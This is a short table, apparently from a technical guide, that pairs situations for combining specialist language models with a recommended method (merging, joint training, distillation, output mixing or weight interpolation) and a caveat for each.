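| Two or three distinct skills, with small weight changes and a model of about 8B or more | Merging | A plain average may recover only half of the gains |
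| Overlapping skills, or a model below about 4B | Joint training or distillation | In several such cases, even the best merge recovered only 78 to 88 percent |
| Five or more specialists, or specialists with long supervised training | Merging, then distillation | Check every domain, since the average can hide a large loss |
| Two values conflict on the same prompts | Joint training with a veto, gate or constraint | Someone must first decide which value takes priority |
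| Users or developers need to change the trade-off later | Mixing outputs, or interpolating weights | Mixing outputs costs more per token, and interpolation needs compatible weights |
| Teams often add or replace components | Separate training, then merging or distillation | Every change requires new tests of the old components |
| Very little computing time | Merging, then supervised distillation if the merge fails | Tune the learning rate before paying for MOPD |
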